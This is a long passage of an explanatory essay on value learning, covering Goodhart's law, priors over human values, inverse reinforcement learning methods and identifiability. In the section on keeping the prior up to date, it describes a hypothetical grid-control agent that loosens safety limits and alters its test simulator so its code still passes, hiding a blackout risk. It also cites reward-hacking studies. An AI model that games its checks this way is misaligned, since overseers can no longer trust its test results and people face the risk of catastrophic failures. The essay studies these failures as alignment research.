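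Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which this gets arbitrarily bad. If no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the person stays above a given level of utility, and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, then optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to any level, however low. Where attributes have a natural floor, as in the example with zero, the loss is limited.

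Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable machine to make a fixed goal safe. They consider goals that judge outcomes only, and they compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit it, which is likely to be catastrophic. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between these two cases. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the machine's goal must contain about the true one:

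information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is a capable machine's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the machine might be unable to bring about a particular safe outcome and so needs a long list of alternatives.

The size of the bound depends heavily on these two numbers. If pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth 0.01 to the designers, the safety threshold is 0.5, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is convincing, but the conclusion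 that safety takes a prohibitive amount of information depends on estimates like these.

The result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which isn't true of human values, as the case of Macron's cousin and the scorpion showed. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that come in known clusters, each with a single value, and argue that the bound stays about as large if the outcomes in a cluster are all equally attainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, and this is where a designer could best challenge the result.

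There is also experimental evidence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model, a network trained to score outputs, and checked the results with a stronger one. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the stronger model's scores. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The stronger model was only a substitute for human judgement, but it let the researchers measure both scores at every stage.

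*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar account of current systems. Early in training, a high score usually means better work. Stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and for those outputs the score reflects superficial signs of quality.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy's score as the true goal plus an error. Strong optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm, which is the danger with the household robot's rare, enormous errors.

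Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, a plan that scores 4 points above average should count as only 2 above. Dewey's value learner makes this adjustment automatically when it averages over its pool, so a machine with the right prior wouldn't be disappointed on average. But Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for the remedy would come from. If designers write them by hand, the remedy relies on the same method that produced the errors in the goal.

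The other reply is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that a goal containing little information can still improve on the starting point if the machine's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour or stop training early. This works, but developers lose the extra capability they built the stronger machine to get.

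Goodhart's law applies only when the prior is misspecified. It explains why an error that does little harm in a weak machine can do great harm in a strong one, so it is the most direct argument against reusing a hand-written prior as learners improve.

### Does the bitter lesson apply to values?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton observed that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He argued that this helps at first, but general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If human values are like these problems, a hand-written prior over them will eventually do worse than a learned one.

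Language is another example. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, with phrases inside larger phrases. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans note that models with this structure built in predicted the next word less accurately than simpler models that treated text as a chain of words. Large neural networks have since outperformed both.

In each of these cases, researchers could measure which method worked better. A chess program wins or loses, and a language model gives the next word a high or a low probability. Values have no such score, because nobody observes them directly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors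 would bring it below 99%. Choosing between the models by predictive accuracy would then favour the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

They also consider the objection that a good model of the goal should predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person takes most care over, and that more data would reveal this advantage. They find this reasonable, but point out that people expected the model with the deeper structure to do better in language for much the same reason, and it did worse.

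Some questions about values may have no answer in the data. In another of their examples, somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Any software that labels the pilot's actions has to assume whether the blow shows anything about what the pilot values. An IRL program can't learn this, because it never observes the mental processes that connect values to actions.

The strongest chess programs learned how to evaluate positions, but their designers still specified by hand what counts as a win. A prior over values contains both kinds of knowledge. Assumptions about how people forget, procrastinate or fall into habits resemble the old chess heuristics, and Sutton's lesson suggests that learning will improve on them. Deciding which of a person's habits express their values is more like defining a win, which computation hasn't done for any game.

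A machine needs a behaviour model to use people's praise or criticism of what it has done as a score, because praise and criticism are also behaviour. A polite guest, for example, may praise bad coffee. So the bitter lesson is a good reason to learn the predictive parts of a prior from data, but it's the weakest of the four as a reason to think that learning can replace the rest.

### Keeping the prior up to date

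A prior that is good enough today may fail as machines become more capable, because they will have more options, and some of those will raise questions their designers never considered. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares these designers to people who write contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into explicit terms, and the terms never cover everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who draw the same comparison, list some of the reasons economists give for the gaps, including mistakes and the effort of thinking and drafting. When a contract has a gap, the parties can renegotiate or go to court, but a machine that is already acting on its reward function will continue to do so.

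Marklund and colleagues describe a software agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while both measures improve. The designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it. Marklund and colleagues think that no particular failure is inevitable, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

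Repairs can fall behind as the household robot searches more plans. Suppose its designers remove nine-tenths of the flaws, so that one plan in 10,000 is flawed instead of one in 1,000. A new robot that considers 100,000 plans instead of 10,000 is as likely to find a flawed one as the old robot was. The designers have to remove nine-tenths of the remaining flaws each time the search grows tenfold, and those flaws are presumably the hardest to notice. This method fails Christiano's test for scalability because nobody knows how much repair work the next jump in capability will require.

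The best reply to the upkeep objection is that people maintain complicated rules all the time. Legislators amend tax codes and engineers patch operating systems, and nobody calls these hopeless because the first version was incomplete. Stronger machines could also help find the gaps. This reply is fair as long as failures are small, people notice them, and repairs arrive before the next jump in capability. But the grid agent's changes to the simulator hide the problem from people, and a blackout would not be a small failure. Upkeep is a serious objection to writing a prior once and leaving it alone. If people keep revising the prior, how serious the objection is depends on the pace of progress and on whether early failures are survivable, and neither is a question about priors themselves.

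### Acting cautiously under uncertainty

A more general reply is that the prior doesn't have to be very good if the machine acts cautiously. It might defer to people while it is unsure, although that protection may end once it has learned all it can. It could also choose actions by a safer rule than Dewey's, which averages over the candidates. Taylor's sketch included two safer rules, voting and minimax.

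Suppose a robot tidying a study finds a box of old letters. It assigns 60% probability to a candidate in which the owner would slightly prefer the letters gone, so throwing them out is worth 1 point, and 40% to a candidate in which the owner treasures them, so throwing them out is worth −100. Leaving them alone is worth 0 in both. Throwing them out averages −39.4, so under Dewey's rule the robot leaves them alone.

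Averaging works here, but it's sensitive to the size of the rewards. Suppose the prior also includes a reward function that has a probability of one in a million and assigns −1 billion to leaving the letters in the box. The average for leaving them then falls to about −1,000, and the robot throws them out because of a reward function that almost certainly isn't the owner's. Taylor calls this a problem of "loudness".

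Under a voting rule, each candidate gets votes in proportion to its probability, however large its numbers are, so the strange new candidate has almost no influence. But the 60% candidate has a majority, so the robot still throws out the letters, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 100 if it is wrong. Voting also fails whenever most of the probability is on the wrong values. For the habitual coffee drinker, the tea candidate would get less than one vote in 200 quadrillion.

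Minimax chooses the policy whose worst result across all the candidates is least bad. In its plain form, it is even more sensitive to strange candidates than averaging, because it ignores their probabilities. Taylor therefore suggested requiring that a policy be at least as good as shutting down according to every candidate. The strange candidate then can't make the robot throw out the letters, because doing so is worse than shutting down according to the candidate that places a high value on them. If the robot can't find an action that meets the requirement, it does nothing. Taylor thought it plausible that some variant of minimax would work for acting conservatively.

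Minimax and broad priors work against each other. Including many candidate reward functions is the best protection against leaving out the true one, but with enough of them, almost any action will be worse than shutting down according to at least one. A robot that must satisfy all of them won't do even a simple chore like dusting a shelf. The designers can get it to act by dropping the least likely candidates, but its probabilities are only as good as the model of human behaviour used to calculate them. A cutoff of one in a million, for example, would also remove the candidate in which a habitual coffee drinker prefers tea, even if that candidate is correct.

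## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer values from behaviour?

People can often do something well without being able to write down what makes it good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. A driver weighs up speed, the distance to the car ahead, the distance to the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could supply the weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward function by hand until the machine behaves as they want. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the weights from examples of driving.

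The idea of inverse reinforcement learning is older than AI alignment. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), Rudolf Kálmán proposed a version for control systems in 1964, and economists later used another called structural estimation. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem for machine learning and gave three algorithms for it. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

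### Why a reward of zero explains everything

IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Like Taylor's vacuum cleaner world, an MDP has states, actions, starting probabilities and a transition function. It also has a reward function and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy.

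For IRL, designers supply all of this except the reward function, along with a record of somebody's behaviour.

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the person's entire policy and knows that it is optimal. The reward function must then satisfy one inequality for every state and every action the person passes over:

Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, other action) × V(s′), with the sums running over every next state s′

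The chosen action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the definition of an optimal policy. The person gets the current state's reward whichever action they take, so that reward cancels and the comparison depends only on the states that follow.

Suppose somebody can spend each hour in the kitchen or the study, and always chooses the study. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of being in the study is 10 times its hourly reward. The value of being in the kitchen is one hour of the kitchen's reward plus 9 times the study's. The inequalities then reduce to a single condition, that the study's reward is at least as high as the kitchen's. Rewards of 1 for the study and 0 for the kitchen satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and 0, or −5 and −6. Zero for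 both also works, because if a person values nothing, every policy has a value of zero and is therefore optimal.

IRL methods therefore need a second objective, as IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. Ng and Russell looked for rewards that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin, and subtracted a penalty for large rewards. If rewards in the example must lie between −1 and 1, a light penalty gives 1 for the study and −1 for the kitchen. Once the weight on the penalty exceeds 2, the method again gives zero for both. Designers choose this weight, which can't be inferred from the person's behaviour.

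### Matching what the expert accumulates

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate an expert without determining which reward function is correct. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. If a machine's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, it earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

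Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights on which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the margin is negligible.

When the algorithm stops, no choice of weights makes the expert clearly better than every policy on the list. The designers can then inspect the policies and pick one, or the machine can choose among them at random in proportions that reproduce the expert's averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm does stop, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward also depends on something the features miss, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the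 size of the missing part. This matters little when the missing part is small, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of the content recommender, it was half of what the designers cared about.

One of the two researchers then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features and produced a recognisable imitation of every style. Most of the weights also made sense. For example, collisions had a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the aggressive driver. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The weight on collisions was slightly positive, although the driver was not trying to hit anything. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees only the performance, not the accuracy of the weights, so a designer who wanted to know what the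 driver valued could have been misled.

### Maximum entropy and the route to work

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that matching averages is ambiguous too, since many mixtures of behaviour have the same averages. Suppose a driver has three routes to work:

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | 4 | 46.6% |
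| Ring road | 25 | 1 | 36.3% |
| Back road | 30 | 0 | 17.1% |

The average trip takes about 23.5 minutes. A machine could match this average by taking the bridge 65% of the time and the back road 35%, or by taking the bridge 30% of the time and the ring road 70%. Matching the average doesn't require the machine to avoid the ring road, as in the first case, or the back road, as in the second.

Maximum-entropy IRL selects the most evenly spread probabilities that match the averages. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.) This avoids adding preferences that the averages don't require. When the outcome of each action is certain, as on a road network, the result is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 applied to whole routes, so a route's probability is proportional to exp(reward).

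The logarithm of the ratio between two routes' shares then equals the difference between their rewards. Let each minute cost the driver a and each unit of toll cost b. The shares in the table then give two equations:

Bridge against back road: ln(46.6 / 17.1) ≈ 1.00 = 10a − 4b

Bridge against ring road: ln(46.6 / 36.3) ≈ 0.25 = 5a − 3b

Doubling the second equation and subtracting it from the first gives 2b = 0.5. Each unit of toll therefore lowers the driver's reward by 0.25 and each minute lowers it by 0.2, so saving a minute is worth 0.8 units of toll to this driver. A different β would change both weights by the same factor and leave the ratio at 0.8. Zero weights no longer fit, because the driver would then take each route on a third of the trips.

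A real road network has far too many routes for this, so the algorithm adjusts the weights step by step. At each step, it calculates the average features predicted by its current weights, compares them with the driver's, and changes the weights to narrow the gap. With all weights at zero, it predicts an average of 25 minutes and a toll of 1.67, while the driver averages 23.5 minutes and 2.23. The first adjustment gives minutes a negative weight and tolls a positive one, because the driver spends less time and pays more in tolls than somebody choosing at random would. As the weight on minutes becomes more negative, the algorithm predicts too many trips over the bridge, so the weight on tolls falls and becomes negative too. Ziebart and colleagues showed that, when each action has only one possible outcome, this search can't get stuck on a fit that is worse than the best one.

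"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) tested its method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data. It represented the road network as a Markov decision process with more than 300,000 road segments and described routes by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Its predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' actual routes for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that estimated the fastest route.

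### Bayesian versions and their priors

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights, whereas Bayesian IRL starts from an explicit prior. Besides their prior for dungeon games, Ramachandran and Amir suggested several simpler ones for the reward of each state. Designers who know nothing about the rewards can use a uniform prior between two limits. If they think most states have negligible rewards, they can use a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero. For a task with a few valuable goals, they can use a Beta distribution with peaks at low and high rewards.

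A method with no explicit prior can still act as if it had one. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards affects the inferred reward as a Laplacian prior would, and Ziebart and colleagues cite a similar result for maximum entropy.

Bayesian IRL also models behaviour differently. It applies the exponential formula to each action in turn and assumes that the person will follow the best route from then on. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a third of the trips. The action-by-action model splits the trips evenly at the first turn, so the two paths that share a turn get a quarter each and the third gets half.

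This changes what a learner infers about the driver. Suppose the ring road and the back road begin with the same turn. At the first junction, the action-by-action model compares the bridge with the ring road, the better of the two routes that share a turn. It then compares the ring road with the back road. Fitted to the same percentages, this model estimates that a minute lowers the reward by about 0.24 and a unit of toll lowers it by about 0.44, so a minute is worth 0.54 units of toll instead of 0.8. Both models reproduce the percentages exactly, but the driver's best route is the ring road under this model and the bridge under the one that gave 0.8.

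Ziebart and colleagues consider the action-by-action model's dependence on road layout a flaw, because the route with the highest reward may not be the most likely one under the model. On the taxi data, its most likely routes matched 77.3% of the distance, only 1.5 percentage points less than those of their own model.

### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods treat IRL as a contest between a reward function and a learner. The reward function is adjusted to score the demonstrations as far as possible above the learner's behaviour, and the learner's behaviour is adjusted to close the gap. Barnes and colleagues describe the classic algorithms as versions of the same contest. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, both sides are neural networks, and the reward comes from a network trained to distinguish demonstrations from imitations. This works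 without hand-picked features, though Barnes and colleagues warn that the training can be unstable. The learned reward can also be uninformative, because after successful training the network can't distinguish the two kinds of behaviour and scores them about equally.

### The case for learning a reward

A machine could copy people's actions directly, without learning a reward function. Abbeel and Ng preferred to learn the reward function because reinforcement learning researchers treat it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

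A reward function is a succinct way to describe behaviour. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 entries, which cover trips to anywhere in town. A table of actions needs 3 million, because each destination requires a separate set of entries. This gave Barnes and colleagues a practical reason to learn rewards. They could calculate a reward for every road segment in advance, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route whenever somebody asked for directions.

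A reward function can also apply to situations nobody has demonstrated. Suppose a tunnel opens that takes the commuter 15 minutes and has a toll of 7. With the weights from the maximum-entropy model, the tunnel's reward is −4.75, slightly higher than the bridge's −5. The formula predicts that the driver will use the tunnel for 37% of trips and the bridge's share will drop to 29%. A program that had only copied the old percentages would have no prediction for the tunnel.

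Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who has developed several IRL methods, explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast, that every learning system needs a built-in bias that controls how it generalises. In IRL, that bias is the assumption that a person is pursuing a goal. The forecast for the tunnel is therefore only as good as that assumption and the list of features.

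The advocates' third argument is that a machine with a person's reward function could achieve that person's goals better than the person does. Unlike Christiano's imitation driver, a machine with the driver's goal of avoiding collisions can brake sooner than a human would. In the commuting example, the bridge is the best route, but the driver takes it less than half the time. Always taking it would be worth about 1.3 minutes a trip.

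This gain exists only if the driver's other choices are mistakes. Perhaps the driver takes the back road when not in a hurry, and would resent paying for the bridge on those days. The maximum-entropy model has no feature for being in a hurry, so it treats that choice as noise.

Abbeel and Ng provided some experimental support for learning rewards. On a 128-by-128 grid, their algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed fewer still when they specified in advance which features mattered. But they had designed this test to match the algorithm's assumptions. The expert was optimal, and the true reward was a weighted sum of the 64 features that the algorithm used.

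### IRL on the world's roads

Barnes and colleagues gave IRL a harder test, using real drivers on real roads. To their knowledge, their study was the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting. They trained on about 110 million trips that Google Maps users made within two weeks, on a road network with 200 million states. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and the final training run took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

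Barnes and colleagues compared their method with a formula that combined predicted travel time with penalties engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. For driving worldwide, the share of correct predictions rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which they report as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, where they had data from fewer places, the share rose from about 45% to 56%, a reported gain of 24.1%. They say they applied the method at large scale in Google Maps.

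In a separate comparison across nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned formula predicted 42.7% of car routes correctly, IRL with a simple weighted sum of features predicted 45.5%, and IRL with a neural network and a separate correction for every road segment predicted 50.3%. With that last reward model, the best IRL algorithm beat the runner-up by only about 0.2 percentage points. Learning the weights therefore helped, but using a more flexible reward model helped more, and the choice among good algorithms made little difference.

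These results complicate the case for IRL because the most accurate reward function was not compact and could not transfer. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters were tied to particular road segments, so they did not apply to roads outside the training data. Models trained in one region also did worse in others. Real differences in local preferences may partly explain this, but it still counts against the idea that a reward function learned in one place will work elsewhere.

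Some of the learned numbers weren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned formula therefore sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment, which improved the directions by compensating for the map's error. Cannell had run into the same problem when he found that a reward function and a model of the world could substitute for each other.

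Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, even after a lot of work to remove bad routes. The trips Google collected may also be a problem, because they all come from people who had the app's navigation switched on and probably had a suggested route in front of them. The model may have partly learned how people respond to the app's earlier advice.

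### Narrow and ambitious value learning

A route planner has to model how a driver weighs travel time against tolls, but not whether the driver ought to look for a job closer to home. Researchers call this narrow value learning, which means learning what a person wants within a particular task or as a step towards some further goal. Ambitious value learning aims to find out everything the person wants, in enough detail for a machine to act on it independently. In both road studies, the destination was part of the data, whereas an ambitious learner would also have to infer why the driver was going there.

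Several researchers have said they use IRL for the narrow task. In the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Wei Dai asked whether the people proposing IRL methods understood how hard the ambitious task was. A commenter who had worked on IRL replied that these methods were meant to learn "shorter-term instrumental preferences". On this view, AI assistants with narrow goals would help people with nearly everything they do, including thinking through decisions with far-reaching effects.

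Shah was more emphatic in a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, a proposal for extending IRL beyond simple, fully specified worlds. He wrote that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley did not think they could just run IRL to get "the one true utility function", and weren't even investigating that plan. Another commenter objected that Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote the 2000 paper on IRL, still seemed to describe that plan in his articles and interviews. Shah agreed that it sounded that way but didn't think it was what Russell actually planned, because the machine's continuing uncertainty about people's preferences was central to Russell's approach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had built that uncertainty into a formal model in which the person can teach the machine.

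Christiano, who had discussed the matter with Russell once, gave a different account, though he admitted he might have misunderstood. He thought Russell wanted machines to learn how people would like to deliberate about hard moral questions and then carry out that deliberation. If so, the machine would learn something fairly narrow first and reach the ambitious goal later. All this evidence comes from forum comments by a few people. It shows that many criticisms of ambitious value learning miss what some IRL researchers are trying to do, but not how common each aim is in the field.

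The narrow plan did not satisfy Wei Dai. He thought computers help first with activities that people already understand mathematically, such as chess and scientific calculation, and that moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit. People with narrow assistants could then become much more powerful before they had a better idea of how to use that power. Christiano replied that this was worth treating as a separate problem from controlling AI, and guessed that philosophical mistakes would do modest harm for some time.

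The narrow approach makes the prior smaller. Ziebart and colleagues needed 22 features, far fewer than we would expect to need to describe everything a taxi driver cares about. But a machine with a narrow goal can still have wide effects, as in Marklund and colleagues' example of the electricity grid. A route planner avoids this mostly because it can only suggest routes.

### What designers still choose by hand

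IRL takes the weights out of the designers' hands. The table shows what the designers of the two road studies still had to decide.

| Choice | Taxis in Pittsburgh (Ziebart and colleagues) | Google Maps (Barnes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Road type, speed, lanes and turns | Predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of road name |
| Hypothesis space | Weighted sums of the features | A neural network plus a correction for each road segment, with no positive rewards |
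| Behaviour model | Exponential formula over whole routes, limited to reasonably good ones | Exponential formula for a set number of steps, then the best route |
| Trips left out | Short, circular or noisy ones | Unusually long ones, ones with loops and ones with poor GPS data |

Omitting a feature can distort the weights inferred for the others. If the designers of the commuting example had recorded minutes but not tolls, the maximum-entropy method would estimate the penalty per minute at about 0.09 instead of 0.2. The driver often takes slower routes because they are cheaper, but without the tolls the method attributes those choices to a weak dislike of extra time. Its predictions would still look reasonable, at 49% for the bridge, 31% for the ring road and 20% for the back road. But it would predict the same share of trips through the new tunnel whether the toll was 7 or 700.

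The Google study did not allow positive rewards, so its model had to treat every road as undesirable or at best neutral. The model could not represent someone who drives for pleasure, and the filter on trips with loops probably removed some of the evidence that such people exist. The restriction had a mathematical purpose. If the penalties on roads are too small, the maximum-entropy formula gives so much weight to longer and longer routes that the calculation does not converge. The restriction is sensible for a navigation app, since few people ask for circular routes, but a household robot with the same restriction could not represent a person who likes cooking.

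Data can help designers make some of these choices. Barnes and colleagues wrote a family of behaviour models in which a driver weighs up every route for a certain number of steps and assumes the best route after that. One step gives the Bayesian model, and an unlimited number gives the maximum-entropy model. Of the settings they tried, ten steps gave the most accurate predictions. They suggest that people may plan this way, thinking more carefully about the next few turns than about distant ones. But the data could only be used to compare models that the researchers had written. The training also began from the engineers' hand-tuned formula, so IRL improved an existing hand-written reward function here.

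Designers also decide what counts as an action. On a road network this is fairly easy, because the actions are turns and GPS records them well enough. *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL methods often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of what a person did and what else they could have done. A household robot with a camera would need a way to do this before it could infer anything. If somebody leaves a cup on the table overnight, the designers have to decide whether that was a choice, and whether the person had considered putting it in the dishwasher.

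Hadfield-Menell describes a simulation study in which he and his colleagues gave a learner a prior that was too narrow, under which a person cared about only a few things. The learner became overconfident about what the person wanted and disobeyed orders more often than it should have.

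## Can behaviour alone show what a person values?

Suppose the designers of a value learner have unlimited data, so they know exactly how likely a person is to take each action in every situation. Identifiability is the question of whether such data would single out one reward function. If the designers already know how the person's values lead to actions, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless or removable. If the machine has to learn that link from the same data, any reward function will fit the data.

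Whether behaviour is enough also depends on what IRL is being used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate somebody and using it to understand them. Abbeel and Ng's learned weights were good enough for imitation, but the positive weight on collisions in one driving style could have misled anyone trying to understand the driver.

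### What a correct behaviour model leaves open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity about the rewards of a person who always acts optimally. Two of them, constant rewards and rescaled rewards, appeared in the example of the kitchen and the study. Rescaling is harmless, because a machine that maximises doubled rewards does the same things. The third source is that the same behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions.

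Mistakes can reduce the ambiguity if the designers know what kind of mistakes to expect. If someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 implies that tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee, whereas always picking tea would show only that they prefer it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons can identify more about a reward function than perfect ones. The extra information matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing only that someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water isn't enough to predict whether they would swap a guaranteed coffee for a coin toss between tea and water. But the result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly.

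A harder ambiguity concerns when a reward arrives. Suppose the person who chooses each hour between the kitchen and the study now chooses the study 73% of the time, whichever room they are in. The designers know that β is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. One reward function gives the person 1 as soon as they choose the study. Another gives nothing for the choice but 1.11 for each hour spent there. That hour comes after the choice, so its reward is discounted to 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1. Both reward functions predict 73%, so no record of this person's choices can show which is correct.

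The two differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. In the discounted total, the −Φ(s) from each move cancels the γΦ(s′) from the previous one, so the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. In the example, Φ is −1.11 for the study and 0 for the kitchen.

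Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when a person follows the maximum-entropy model. Every reward function that fits has the form:

R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′), with the sum running over every next state s′

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The designers can assign any value v to each state, and the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. This leaves one free number per state. The house has two rooms with two choices in each, so the designers need four rewards, but the behaviour gives them only two independent probabilities. One of the two free numbers is a constant added to every reward, which makes no difference. The other determines whether the person likes choosing the study or being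 in it.

To settle this, the designers need to see the same values under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. Suppose a second person shares the first person's values but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward comes from choosing the study, this person also chooses it 73% of the time. If the reward comes from being there, it counts for only 0.56 at the moment of choice, and this person chooses the study 64% of the time.

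The conditions have to differ clearly. With a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.5, the second figure would be 72%, and the designers would need several thousand choices to distinguish it from 73%. The designers also have to know both discount factors and be right that the two people have the same values.

A deadline can provide similar information about one person. If the day ends after the next choice, someone who enjoys only being in the study has no reason to prefer it, so they choose it half the time. Someone who enjoys the choice itself picks it 73% of the time. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied behaviour with a fixed final step, in environments where each action has only one possible outcome and every position can be reached from every other. They proved that, with a distant enough deadline, the reward for each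 action can be identified under the maximum-entropy model, up to a constant, if and only if the environment doesn't force movement into a regular cycle.

Kim and colleagues consider a neuroscientist who wants to know what a mouse in a maze values. Suppose the rooms alternate between black and white, like the squares of a chessboard, and the mouse has to move at every step. All routes of the same length from the same starting room then pass through the same number of white rooms, so the scientist can't tell whether the mouse likes white rooms in general. Kim and colleagues advise letting the mouse stay where it is, so that some routes include more white rooms than others. They leave most random environments to future work, but they do show that if the next room is random whatever the animal does, its behaviour can't reveal which room it prefers.

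### Rewards that fail when the environment changes

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same and the behaviour model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a learner using the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model will learn a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. But one of the main reasons for learning a reward function is to use it in new situations, like the commuter's new tunnel.

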